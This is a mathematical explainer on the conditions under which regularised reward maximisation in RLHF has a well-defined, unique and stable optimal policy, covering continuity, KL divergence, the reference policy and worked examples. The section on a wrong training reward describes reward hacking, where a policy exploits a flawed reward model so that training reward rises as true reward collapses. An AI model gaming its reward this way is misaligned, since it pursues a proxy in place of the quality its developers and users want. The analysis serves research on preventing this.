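# When regularised reward maximisation is well defined: conditions on the regulariser and the reference policy

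## The objective, the reference policy and what "well defined" means

Regularised reward maximisation is the problem of finding a policy, or way of acting, that earns a high reward while keeping a penalty low. The penalty, called the regulariser, usually grows with the policy's distance from a reference policy that someone already trusts. This problem is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models on people's judgements of their answers. As with any maximisation problem, a solution may not exist or may not be unique. The objective may be minus infinity for some policies, it may approach an upper bound that no policy reaches, or many policies may attain the same maximum. Which of these can happen depends on the regulariser and the reference policy.

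### Policies, returns and penalties

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule "on below 70°F, off otherwise" is a policy that gives probability 1 to a single action in every state. Choosing between on and off by tossing a coin is also a policy, and it gives each action probability 1/2.

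The return J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy. If a task never ends, this total can diverge. For example, a thermostat that holds its temperature forever receives a reward of 1 at every step, so the sum is infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Lambert justifies discounting on the grounds that it keeps the objective of a continuing task well defined. With γ = 0.9, the thermostat's total is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

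The policy set Π contains all possible policies. With one state and three actions, a policy is three nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, so Π is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always take the same action, and its edges are the policies that never take at least one of the three. With more actions, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional probability simplex. With more states, there is one simplex per state, and a policy consists of one point from each simplex, chosen independently. If there are finitely many states and actions, Π is bounded and also closed, meaning that it includes its edges and corners. The argument that a best policy exists will use both properties.

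A regulariser ω is a function that assigns a number to each policy, and the regularised problem is to

maximise J(π) − λω(π) over all π in Π.

The regularisation strength λ, a positive number, sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. The function ω could measure many things, such as how predictable the policy is, but in RLHF it measures how far the policy departs from a fixed reference policy, π_ref.

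### The objective of RLHF

For a language model the state is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The episode then ends: as Lambert describes the standard set-up, the response does not determine the next prompt, the reward arrives once for the full response, and there is no discounting. A second difference from the thermostat is that nobody can write the reward down. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts and fitted a reward model r(x, y) to their choices. They then started the policy as a copy of the language model they had, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and trained it on the modified reward

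r(x, y) − λ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the language model they started from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so in expectation the policy maximises

J(π) − λ KL(π‖π_ref).

We write the weight as λ throughout. It is β in Ziegler and colleagues, τ in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), and 1/η in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* by Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026). The reference policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers written by people.

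The objective penalises departure from the reference policy because the reward model is a proxy trained on only certain kinds of text. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy free to drift may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. Ziegler and colleagues also used the KL penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where people judged only the style of a continuation.

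In RLHF, a reward model fitted to comparisons fixes only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The constant also shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. The maximum value therefore has little meaning of its own in RLHF, and the maximising policy is what matters. The set of possible responses is very large but finite. For the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues used in their style tasks, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are roughly 10¹¹³ possibilities, so Π is still a simplex.

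### What KL divergence measures

For a single prompt and a finite set of responses,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y, and a response with π(y) = 0 contributes nothing. In plain words: draw a response from π, ask how many times likelier π makes it than π_ref does, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. Identical policies have a KL of zero. Single terms can be negative, where π makes a response rarer than it was, but the total never is.

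With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted λ during training to hold the KL near 8 nats. At that level, a typical response from the new policy is about e⁸, or 3,000, times more likely under that policy than under the old one. Spread over 24 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

KL is not a true distance, though engineers often call it one, because KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) generally differ. The RLHF objective uses the version with π first, called reverse KL, which heavily penalises responses that are common under π but rare under π_ref. If π gives some probability to a response to which π_ref gives none, the ratio π/π_ref has a zero denominator and the KL is infinite. A finite KL therefore requires π to be zero wherever π_ref is zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the same condition alongside an objective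 of the same form.

### Three responses

We will test each condition on a small example with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the worst response is the most likely and the best is the least likely. The strength λ is 1, so one nat of KL lowers the objective by as much as one unit of reward raises it.

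The reference policy has a return of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and its penalty is zero. The policy that always answers C has a return of 2. It gives C a probability of 1, ten times the reference policy's 0.1, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 10, about 2.30, and the penalty exceeds its return.

| Policy | Return J | KL from the reference | J − KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
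| Always A | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Always C | 2 | 2.30 | −0.30 |
| One third each | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

All three corners of the triangle do worse than keeping the reference policy, and an even mixture does better. The best policy must lie inside the triangle, and the section on KL below gives its formula. The even mixture also shows that KL is asymmetric, since its divergence from the reference is 0.24 while the reference's divergence from it is 0.20.

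### Four meanings of "well defined"

Such a problem can be well defined in four senses, and it can be well defined in some of them but not others.

"Well defined" can mean that every policy has a finite score. *Will it Blend?* (2018), a paper on combining the solutions of separate tasks, uses the phrase in this sense when it says that the value of each policy is well defined because reward and KL are both bounded. The three-response example meets this condition. Returns lie between 0 and 2, and the KL never exceeds ln 10 because no response can become more than ten times likelier than under the reference. If the reference gave C a probability of zero, every policy that sometimes answered C would score minus infinity.

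"Well defined" can also mean that some policy attains the maximum. Finite scores do not guarantee this. For example, policies' scores could approach 1 without any policy reaching it, so that every policy is beaten by another. There is then no optimal policy, and a formula derived by assuming that one exists describes nothing. Some papers do make this assumption. The general lemma in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explicitly assumes that an optimal policy exists, and the paper then proves that this policy is the only global maximiser.

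A maximum can also be attained when some policies do not have finite scores. For example, the reference that never answers C has zero penalty relative to itself, so its score equals its return, which is finite, and the best achievable score is at least that high. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this observation in a proof to rule out policies with an infinite penalty, so a maximiser can assign positive probability only where the reference does.

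A problem can have more than one maximiser. If we change the rewards in the example to 0, 2 and 2 and drop the penalty, every policy that never answers A has a return of 2. Every point on one edge of the triangle is then optimal, and the reward gives no basis for choosing among them. The KL penalty removes this tie. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) infers a unique maximiser from the strict concavity of the penalised objective, meaning that its graph lies strictly above every chord.

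The most demanding property is stability: a small change in the reward should move the maximiser only a little. This matters in practice because learned rewards are noisy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies discounted problems and finds that stability fails when actions are tied. Without a regulariser, a change of size ε in the reward moves the optimal values by at most ε/(1 − γ), but the optimal policy can change abruptly. With rewards 0, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, raising the reward of C by a thousandth makes "always C" the only optimum, and raising that of B by a thousandth makes it "always B". Xu shows that even a policy that splits m tied actions evenly jumps by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance when an arbitrarily small change in the reward favours one of them. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, and for two tied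 responses the jump is one half.

With an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness with weight λ, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. Xu proves that the optimal policies for two reward functions then differ, in total variation, by at most the largest difference between the rewards divided by 2λ(1 − γ). In a one-step problem γ drops out, so with λ = 1 a reward error of 0.01 moves the policy by no more than 0.005. The bound loosens as λ shrinks. It also holds for KL penalties, because a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed amount, λ ln π_ref(y), added to the reward of each response, and this amount cancels from the difference between two reward functions. The argument requires π_ref(y) > 0 for every response, because otherwise the logarithm is infinite.

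Here, "well defined" means that scores are finite and the maximum is attained. Uniqueness and stability are treated as separate properties. With finitely many states and actions, finite rewards and, if the task never ends, discounting, plain J already has finite scores and a best policy, which in the example is "always C". In this setting, a regulariser can only break these two properties, and ω is required to be continuous to prevent that. Whenever policies tie for best, plain J lacks uniqueness and stability, which a regulariser can supply. In one-step problems, strict convexity of ω makes the maximiser unique, and continuity then ensures that it does not jump. A proportional bound like Xu's requires a stronger form of curvature, which KL has.

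The usual conditions are that the regulariser ω is continuous and nonnegative and, where ω is the KL divergence, that the reference policy π_ref is nowhere zero. Nonnegativity has no obvious counterpart among the four properties. The condition on the reference policy varies in strength. Wu and colleagues require π_ref to give every response to every prompt a probability above zero. Fan requires only that π_ref be positive wherever π is, but adds that rewards must be bounded above. Zhao likewise requires only that the reference policy cover whatever the candidate policies can produce. The usual conditions are therefore best read as three separate claims, namely that a best policy may fail to exist if ω is not continuous, that a penalty which dips below zero does some harm, and that a single zero in the reference policy makes the problem ill defined.

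## Continuity of the regulariser and the existence of a best policy

If the regulariser ω is continuous and there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy attains the maximum of J(π) − λω(π). The proof uses the facts that the policy set Π is closed and bounded, that the return J is continuous (given discounting, if the task never ends), and that a continuous function on such a set attains its maximum. The proof does not require convexity or a formula for the best policy.

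### Why a maximum exists

With finitely many states and actions, Π is bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and closed because it includes its boundary. Such a set is called compact.

In a one-step problem the return is Σ π(y)r(y), a weighted sum of the action probabilities, and its continuity is obvious. With many steps, the policy also affects which states come later. Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the expected total from a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected total from the next state. Let r_π be the vector of expected immediate rewards under π, one entry per state, and let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The vector V_π of expected totals then satisfies V_π = r_π + γP_π V_π, so

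V_π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π,

and J(π) is the average of V_π over the possible starting states.

The matrix I − γP_π is invertible whenever γ is below 1. If it were not, some nonzero vector v would satisfy v = γP_π v. But each entry of P_π v is an average of entries of v, so every entry of γP_π v has absolute value strictly below the largest absolute value in v, and the two vectors cannot be equal.

Cramer's rule expresses each entry of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ as a determinant divided by det(I − γP_π). The entries of P_π and r_π are linear in the action probabilities, and a determinant is a sum of products of entries. J is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, each of degree at most the number of states. The denominator is never zero, so J is continuous. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove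 the same result for an agent whose actions depend only on a partial observation of the state.

In a two-state example from Dadashi and colleagues, the agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens. If it leaves with probability p at each step, the return is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which is a smooth but nonlinear function of p. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.53 at p = 0.1, 0.91 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1.

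The last step is the extreme value theorem. Let M be the least upper bound of the scores J(π) − λω(π). For each positive whole number n, some policy π_n scores more than M − 1/n. Because Π is bounded, a subsequence of these policies converges, and because Π is closed, the limit is also a policy. The score is continuous, so the limit's score is the limit of the scores, which is M. If the scores had no upper bound, the same construction would produce a policy with an infinite score, which is impossible because every policy's score is finite.

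The argument also covers penalties that the agent incurs in every state it visits. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, subtract such a penalty, Ω(π), from the expected rewards. With the penalty's weight included in Ω, the regularised value is (I − γP_π)⁻¹(r_π − Ω(π)), which is continuous in π if Ω is.

### Three ways to lose the maximum

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of the better action, and its return is p. Let the penalty be 1 for the two deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1, and 0 for all others, with λ = 1. Every policy with 0 < p < 1 scores p, so scores can be arbitrarily close to 1, but the policy with p = 1 scores 1 − 1 = 0. The least upper bound is therefore 1, and no policy attains it. The sequence in the proof still converges to a policy,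 p = 1, but the score drops there. A smaller λ does not help, because p = 1 scores 1 − λ, which is below 1 for every positive λ.

Convexity does not prevent this. The penalty above is already convex, since raising a constant function at the two ends of an interval leaves its graph on or below every chord. Adding p²/4 makes it strictly convex. The score is then p − p²/4 for p strictly between 0 and 1, which rises towards 3/4 without reaching it, and −1/4 at p = 1. So there is no maximiser; strict convexity ensures only that there is at most one.

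Geist and colleagues define the regularised problem by a maximum over the simplex in each state, for any strongly convex Ω (one whose curvature stays above some positive constant), and state that the maximiser is unique. But p²/4 with the two jumps is also strongly convex, so the definition relies on an unstated assumption of continuity or something close to it. Their examples, including negative entropy, are continuous, and the results hold for them.

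A maximum can also fail to exist because the policy set is not closed. Programs often store a policy as unrestricted real numbers called logits and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function. This makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With two actions, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the difference between the logits. A difference of 5 gives p = 0.993 and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, but no finite difference gives 1. Without a penalty, every softmax policy is therefore worse than some other softmax policy. According to *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the softmax problem "has no optimal solution" except in degenerate cases. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) likewise states that the parameters approach the deterministic optimum only by going to infinity.

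Both papers consider regularisers that keep the parameters finite. One is the logarithmic barrier, which for two actions is −ln p − ln(1 − p) and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. With λ = 0.01, the best policy has p ≈ 0.990, a logit difference of about 4.6. The penalty has to be steep near the edge to keep the parameters finite. With a penalty of p² and the same λ, the score rises all the way to p = 1, so the softmax problem still has no solution.

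A third possibility is that the return itself is discontinuous. In the example of staying or leaving with no discounting (γ = 1), J is 1 for every leaving probability p > 0, because the agent eventually leaves and collects 1, and J is 0 at p = 0, because the agent never leaves. With the continuous penalty ω = p and λ = 1/2, the score is 1 − p/2 for p > 0 and 0 at p = 0. Among positive values of p, a smaller one always scores higher, so the least upper bound is again 1 and no policy attains it.

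Discounting restores the maximum. The best leaving probability is about 0.39 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.13 at γ = 0.99, and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Müller and Montúfar face a related difficulty when they replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step, where they assume that every policy has a unique stationary distribution, meaning a single possible long-run pattern of states and actions. The policy that never leaves violates this assumption because the agent stays forever in whichever of the two states it starts in.

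### Lower semicontinuity is enough

Continuity of ω is sufficient for a maximum to exist, but not necessary. If we reverse the jump in the two-action example, so that the penalty is 0 for the two deterministic policies and 1 for all others, the score is p − 1 for p strictly between 0 and 1, and 1 at p = 1. The penalty is still discontinuous, but always taking the better action is the best policy.

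The direction of the jump makes the difference. The existence proof uses continuity of ω only at the end, to show that the limiting policy scores at least M. For this, it is enough that the penalty at a limit point is never above the limit of nearby penalties. A function with this property is called lower semicontinuous. It may jump down at a point but never up. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013), in *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, give an equivalent definition that is often easier to check. A function is lower semicontinuous if, for every number c, the set of points where it is at most c is closed. For the penalty that jumps up at certainty, the set where ω ≤ 1/2 is the interval 0 < p < 1, which is not closed. For the reversed penalty, the set contains only the two endpoints, so it is closed.

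This weaker condition also allows infinite penalties. The logarithmic barrier, for example, is infinite at p = 0 and p = 1, so it is not a continuous real-valued function on Π, but it is lower semicontinuous. Feinberg and colleagues prove that minimisers exist even when a function takes infinite values, and we can apply their result to λω − J. For each c above the infimum of λω − J, the policies with λω − J ≤ c form a nonempty compact set. These sets are nested, so compactness implies that they have a point in common. That point minimises λω − J and so maximises J − λω.

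If every policy has an infinite penalty, all policies tie at minus infinity and the theorem is true but useless. The full condition is therefore that ω is lower semicontinuous, never minus infinity, and finite for at least one policy. In optimisation, "proper" covers the last two requirements. Lin, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies*, begin their definition of an admissible regulariser with a "proper lower semicontinuous convex function". They study business decisions, such as how much stock to order, and their policies map available information to decisions, but the optimisation problem has the same form. They add further conditions, including strong convexity and a slope that becomes infinite at the boundary, and prove that there is then exactly one optimum, which lies away from the boundary. Their examples include the logarithmic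 barrier and an entropic regulariser. The entropic regulariser stays finite at the boundary although its slope does not, so a regulariser can keep the optimum inside the simplex without taking infinite values.

Infinite penalties can also express constraints. *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows any closed convex regulariser, where "closed" essentially means lower semicontinuous, and mentions indicator functions as a way to model constraints on the policy. An indicator function is 0 for allowed policies and infinite for the rest. It is lower semicontinuous exactly when the set of allowed policies is closed. In the two-action example, the constraint p ≤ 0.9 gives a best policy, p = 0.9, whereas p < 0.9 gives none. The softmax failure is the same kind of failure as the one at a jump, because restricting p to values strictly between 0 and 1 amounts to adding a penalty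 that jumps from 0 to infinity at the two ends.

The return can be discontinuous too, provided that it is upper semicontinuous, which means that it can jump up at a point but not down. In a robust decision problem, the designer does not know the transition probabilities and judges each policy by its worst return over a set of possibilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the lowest of many continuous functions may be discontinuous but is always upper semicontinuous. An optimal policy still exists, although it may have to depend on the history as well as the present state. Subtracting a lower semicontinuous penalty from an upper semicontinuous return leaves the score upper semicontinuous, so the existence argument covers this case on any compact policy set.

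When the reward is fixed, a best policy can exist even without lower semicontinuity. Suppose the penalty is 1 at p = 0 and 0 everywhere else. With rewards 0 and 1, the jump occurs at the worst policy, and p = 1 still attains the maximum score of 1. With rewards 1 and 0, the score is 1 − p for positive p but 1 − λ at p = 0, so no maximum exists. In RLHF, developers usually choose the form of the penalty without knowing which responses the learned reward will favour, so it makes sense to require lower semicontinuity everywhere.

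### Continuity does not make the maximiser unique

Suppose two actions have equal rewards, so that every policy has the same return, and let the penalty be ω = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. This penalty is continuous and nonnegative. It is 0 for the two deterministic policies and positive for every mixture of them, with a maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. The regularised problem therefore has two maximisers, "always the first action" and "always the second". Without the penalty, every policy would be optimal, so the regulariser reduces the number of maximisers from infinitely many to two but does not make the maximiser unique.

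The penalty p(1 − p) is strictly concave. If ω were instead strictly convex, as KL is, a one-step problem could not have two maximisers, because the policy halfway between them would have the average of their returns and less than the average of their penalties.

The failure of uniqueness also makes the solution unstable. Let the second action be better than the first by d, which may be negative. Relative to the reward of the first action, the score is dp − λp(1 − p). This is convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The best policy is p = 1 if d is positive and p = 0 if d is negative. As d rises through zero, the best score, which is the larger of d and 0, changes continuously, but the best policy jumps from p = 0 to p = 1.

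### How the optimum responds to the reward and to λ

Claude Berge's 1959 theorem shows that this pattern is general. Suppose the score depends continuously on both the policy and some parameters, and the set of allowed policies is compact and varies continuously with those parameters. Then the maximum score is a continuous function of the parameters. The set of maximisers is nonempty, compact and upper semicontinuous, which means that if the parameters change slightly, every new maximiser lies close to some old one.

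Here the parameters are the rewards and the strength λ. The policy set does not depend on either, so Berge's theorem's condition on the allowed policies holds trivially. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) uses the same fact when it applies the theorem to the choice of action probabilities in each state. If ω is continuous, the score is jointly continuous in the rewards, λ and π, so the theorem applies.

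If the reward changes by ε, the maximum score changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), with or without a regulariser, because the penalty does not depend on the reward. If λ changes by δ, every score, and therefore the maximum, changes by at most |δ| times the largest value of |ω|, which is finite because ω is continuous on a compact set.

The policy behaves differently because a small change in the reward can suddenly remove actions from the optimal set, but cannot add actions that were far from optimal. Xu derives the instability of unregularised policies from this asymmetry. If there is only one maximiser to begin with, every maximiser after a small change must lie close to it, so the policy cannot jump at that starting point.

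A change in λ can also make the best policy jump. With rewards 0 and 1 and the continuous penalty ω = p, the score is (1 − λ)p. The best policy is p = 1 for λ below 1 and p = 0 for λ above 1, and at λ = 1 all policies tie. The maximum score falls steadily from 1 to 0 as λ rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 afterwards. Tuning λ on this problem therefore does not produce a gradual trade-off between reward and penalty.

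This form of Berge's theorem does not apply when the penalty can be infinite, and even the maximum score can jump when λ reaches zero. For example, if the penalty is infinite for p > 1/2 and zero otherwise, the maximum score is 1/2 for every positive λ but 1 without a penalty.

The limit of small λ is better behaved when the penalty is finite and continuous. In the three-response example with rewards 0, 2 and 2, every policy that avoids A is optimal at λ = 0. For positive λ, the KL penalty leaves one optimum. B and C have equal rewards, so this optimum keeps their ratio under the reference policy, which is three to one. As λ shrinks, the optimum approaches the policy (0, 0.75, 0.25). Berge's theorem implies that any limit must be optimal at λ = 0, but it does not determine which optimal policy the limit will be. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov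 Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that KL-regularised optima always converge to one particular optimal policy. In this example, it is the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

Müller and Cayci also bound the return that regularisation costs. Let π* be a policy that maximises J alone and π_λ one that maximises the regularised objective. Since π_λ has at least as high a regularised score as π*,

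J(π*) − λω(π*) ≤ J(π_λ) − λω(π_λ) ≤ J(π_λ),

so the lost return is at most λω(π*). In the example, the KL divergence of (0, 0.75, 0.25) from the reference is 0.92, and the loss at λ = 0.1 is at most 0.09. The true loss is far smaller, about six billionths, which fits their sharper result that the loss falls exponentially in 1/λ. The simple bound holds for many other regularisers, but it has two requirements: a maximiser π_λ must exist, and the penalty in the last inequality must not be negative.

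## Nonnegativity of the regulariser and a zero at the reference policy

A best policy can exist even if the regulariser ω takes negative values. Adding a constant c to ω lowers every policy's score by λc, so the maximisers stay the same. In the three-response example, KL − 5 is negative for every policy because the KL never exceeds 2.30. Using KL − 5 as the penalty raises the reference policy's score from 0.5 to 5.5 and the even mixture's from 0.76 to 5.76, so the even mixture is still ahead by 0.26.

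Nonnegativity is also easy to arrange in a one-step problem. A lower semicontinuous penalty attains a minimum on a closed and bounded policy set, and subtracting that minimum makes the penalty nonnegative without changing which policies maximise the regularised objective. Requiring ω to be both nonnegative and zero at π_ref is a stronger condition, because it implies that no policy has a lower penalty than the reference policy. If some policy does have a lower penalty, adding a constant to ω cannot make it satisfy this condition.

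### Guarantees relative to the reference policy

If ω is nonnegative, the regularised score J(π) − λω(π) never exceeds the return J(π). If ω(π_ref) = 0 as well, the reference policy scores J(π_ref), so the best score lies between J(π_ref) and max J. In the example, these bounds are 0.5 and 2, and the best score is 0.77.

Let π* now denote a policy that maximises the regularised objective. It scores at least as high as the reference policy:

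J(π*) − λω(π*) ≥ J(π_ref) − λω(π_ref).

With ω(π_ref) = 0, this becomes

J(π*) ≥ J(π_ref) + λω(π*).

The optimum therefore earns back at least the whole of its penalty in extra return. If ω is nonnegative, it follows that J(π*) ≥ J(π_ref). And since J(π*) cannot exceed max J,

ω(π*) ≤ (max J − J(π_ref))/λ.

Neither bound requires convexity. In the example with λ = 1, the best policy is roughly (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), with a return of 1.06 and a KL of 0.30. The first bound guarantees a return of at least 0.80, and the second allows a KL of up to 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the second bound allows 15 nats, which has no effect because the KL cannot exceed 2.30.

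For KL, the gain in return can be calculated exactly. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) uses the policy that generated the training data as the reference and shows that the best score exceeds this policy's return by λKL(π_ref‖π*). The return itself therefore rises by λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example, the two divergences are 0.2970 and 0.2675, and the return rises by their sum, from 0.5 to 1.0645.

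Optimising with an entropy bonus can lower the return. Suppose there are two actions with rewards 0 and 1, and the current policy takes the better one with probability 0.9. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy takes it with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73, so the return falls from 0.9 to 0.73. Adding ln 2 to the penalty, which is the negative entropy, makes it nonnegative but does not help, because its minimum is still at the uniform policy. If the penalty is instead the KL divergence from the current policy, the probability rises to 0.96.

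Geist and colleagues construct a regulariser by taking a strongly convex function and subtracting its tangent at the reference policy. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the difference, called a Bregman divergence, is nonnegative and is zero at the reference policy. When the convex function is negative entropy, the difference is the KL divergence.

Some algorithms make the latest policy the new reference after each round. If each round finds an exact optimum, the first bound implies that the return never falls and that the penalties over all rounds sum to at most (max J − J(π₀))/λ, where π₀ is the initial policy. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) proves monotonic improvement for a KL-regularised scheme with alternating updates, using the fact that KL is nonnegative.

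### When the training reward is wrong

In these bounds, J is the return under the training reward, which may be wrong. If the reward model in the three-response example gives C a reward of 2 but C's true reward is −2, optimisation raises the training return from 0.5 to 1.06 and lowers the true return from 0.1 to −0.31.

This also happens in practice. In the plain reinforcement learning runs of *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the training reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Developers usually cannot see such a fall directly, because they do not have the true reward during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL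 penalty as the most common remedy when the reward model was trained on samples from the initial policy, but notes that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

The bound on ω(π*) still holds when the reward is wrong, and gives some protection. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two policies is at most √(KL/2). If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true return can fall by at most this distance. A KL of 0.02 therefore limits the fall to 0.1, but at 2 nats or more the inequality gives no guarantee. At the 8 nats of Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, any protection has to come from the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses.

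### Why KL is nonnegative

The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, the weighted average of f over some numbers is at least f of their weighted average. If f is strictly convex, the two are equal only when all the numbers with positive weight are the same.

Take f(x) = x ln x, with f(0) = 0, which is strictly convex. If π gives some probability to a response to which π_ref gives none, the KL is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, summing over the responses with π_ref(y) > 0,

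KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ≥ f(Σ π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y)) = f(1) = 0.

The sum inside the last f is Σ π(y), which is 1. Equality requires the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to be the same for every response in the sum. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the ratio must be 1, so the two policies are identical. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof for general probability distributions.

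For the even mixture in the example, the ratios are 0.56, 1.11 and 3.33, and the values of f are −0.33, 0.12 and 4.01. Their average, weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is 0.24, which is the KL in the first table.

### Negative entropy and unnormalised references

The proof requires the reference weights to add up to 1. Negative entropy, Σ π(y) ln π(y), has the same form as KL but with a weight of 1 on every action. With |A| actions, it ranges from −ln|A| for the uniform policy to 0 for a deterministic one. Dividing the weights by |A| turns them into the uniform policy and adds ln|A| to the penalty:

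KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(y) ln π(y) + ln|A|.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) describes a KL penalty with a uniform reference as an entropy bonus "up to a constant". In a one-step problem, negative entropy and KL to the uniform policy give the same best policy but different best scores. With rewards 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, the best score is 2.41 under negative entropy and 1.31 under KL. The first score is above 2, the highest return any policy could earn, so it is not a cautious estimate of the return.

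With infinitely many actions, adding a constant may not be enough to make the penalty nonnegative. Perlaza and colleagues consider a normal distribution with variance σ² and, as reference, the Lebesgue measure, which gives each interval of the real line a weight equal to its length. The relative entropy is then −½ ln(2πeσ²). It is zero when σ² is 1/(2πe), about 0.059, even though the distribution differs from the reference, and it is negative for any larger variance. It falls without limit as σ² grows, so no added constant makes it nonnegative for every variance. If every action had the same reward, a wider distribution would always score higher, so there would be no best policy.

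### How much return the penalty can cost

The bound on lost return at the end of the previous section required a nonnegative penalty. Geist and colleagues prove one that does not. Suppose the penalty in each state always lies between L and U. In a task that never ends, the total discounted penalty then lies between L/(1 − γ) and U/(1 − γ). A policy that maximises J loses at most λU/(1 − γ) to the penalty, so the best regularised score is at least max J − λU/(1 − γ). The penalty lowers the score of π* by at least λL/(1 − γ), so its return is at least the best score plus that amount. Together these give

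max J − J(π*) ≤ λ(U − L)/(1 − γ).

Geist and colleagues derive the result from regularised Bellman operators, which the section on many-step problems explains. Adding a constant to ω shifts L and U equally, so negative entropy and KL to the uniform policy have the same bound, with U − L = ln|A|. With λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, regularisation lowers the total return by at most 1.39 for four actions and 10.8 for 50,000. The total return can be as high as 100 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. If ω can be infinite, U is infinite and the bound gives no information.

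The true loss is often much smaller than the bound. In the three-response example with λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.23 and the loss is 0.00014. The smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best determines the rate in Müller and Cayci's exponential bound. Here that amount is 1, so the loss is of the order of e⁻¹⁰. The bound of Geist and colleagues must hold for every reward function, including ones where the shortfall is comparable to λ. For example, if one of 50,000 actions is better than all the others by 8.8λ, the loss from regularising with KL to the uniform policy is about 7.8λ in one step, and the bound is 10.8λ.

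### When episodes can end early

Adding a constant to the regulariser can change how policies rank when they can influence the length of an episode. Adding c to the penalty at each step lowers the undiscounted score by λc times the expected number of steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's score changes by the same amount. Otherwise, a positive c favours policies that end episodes sooner, and a negative c favours policies that prolong them.

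Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, show this on a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops. Its actions are numbers between −1 and 1, so a uniformly random policy has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.7. With an entropy weight of 0.2, this policy earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, for a net reward of about 0.09, so the agent does better by never finishing. In their experiment, an agent trained with this fixed weight made hardly any progress.

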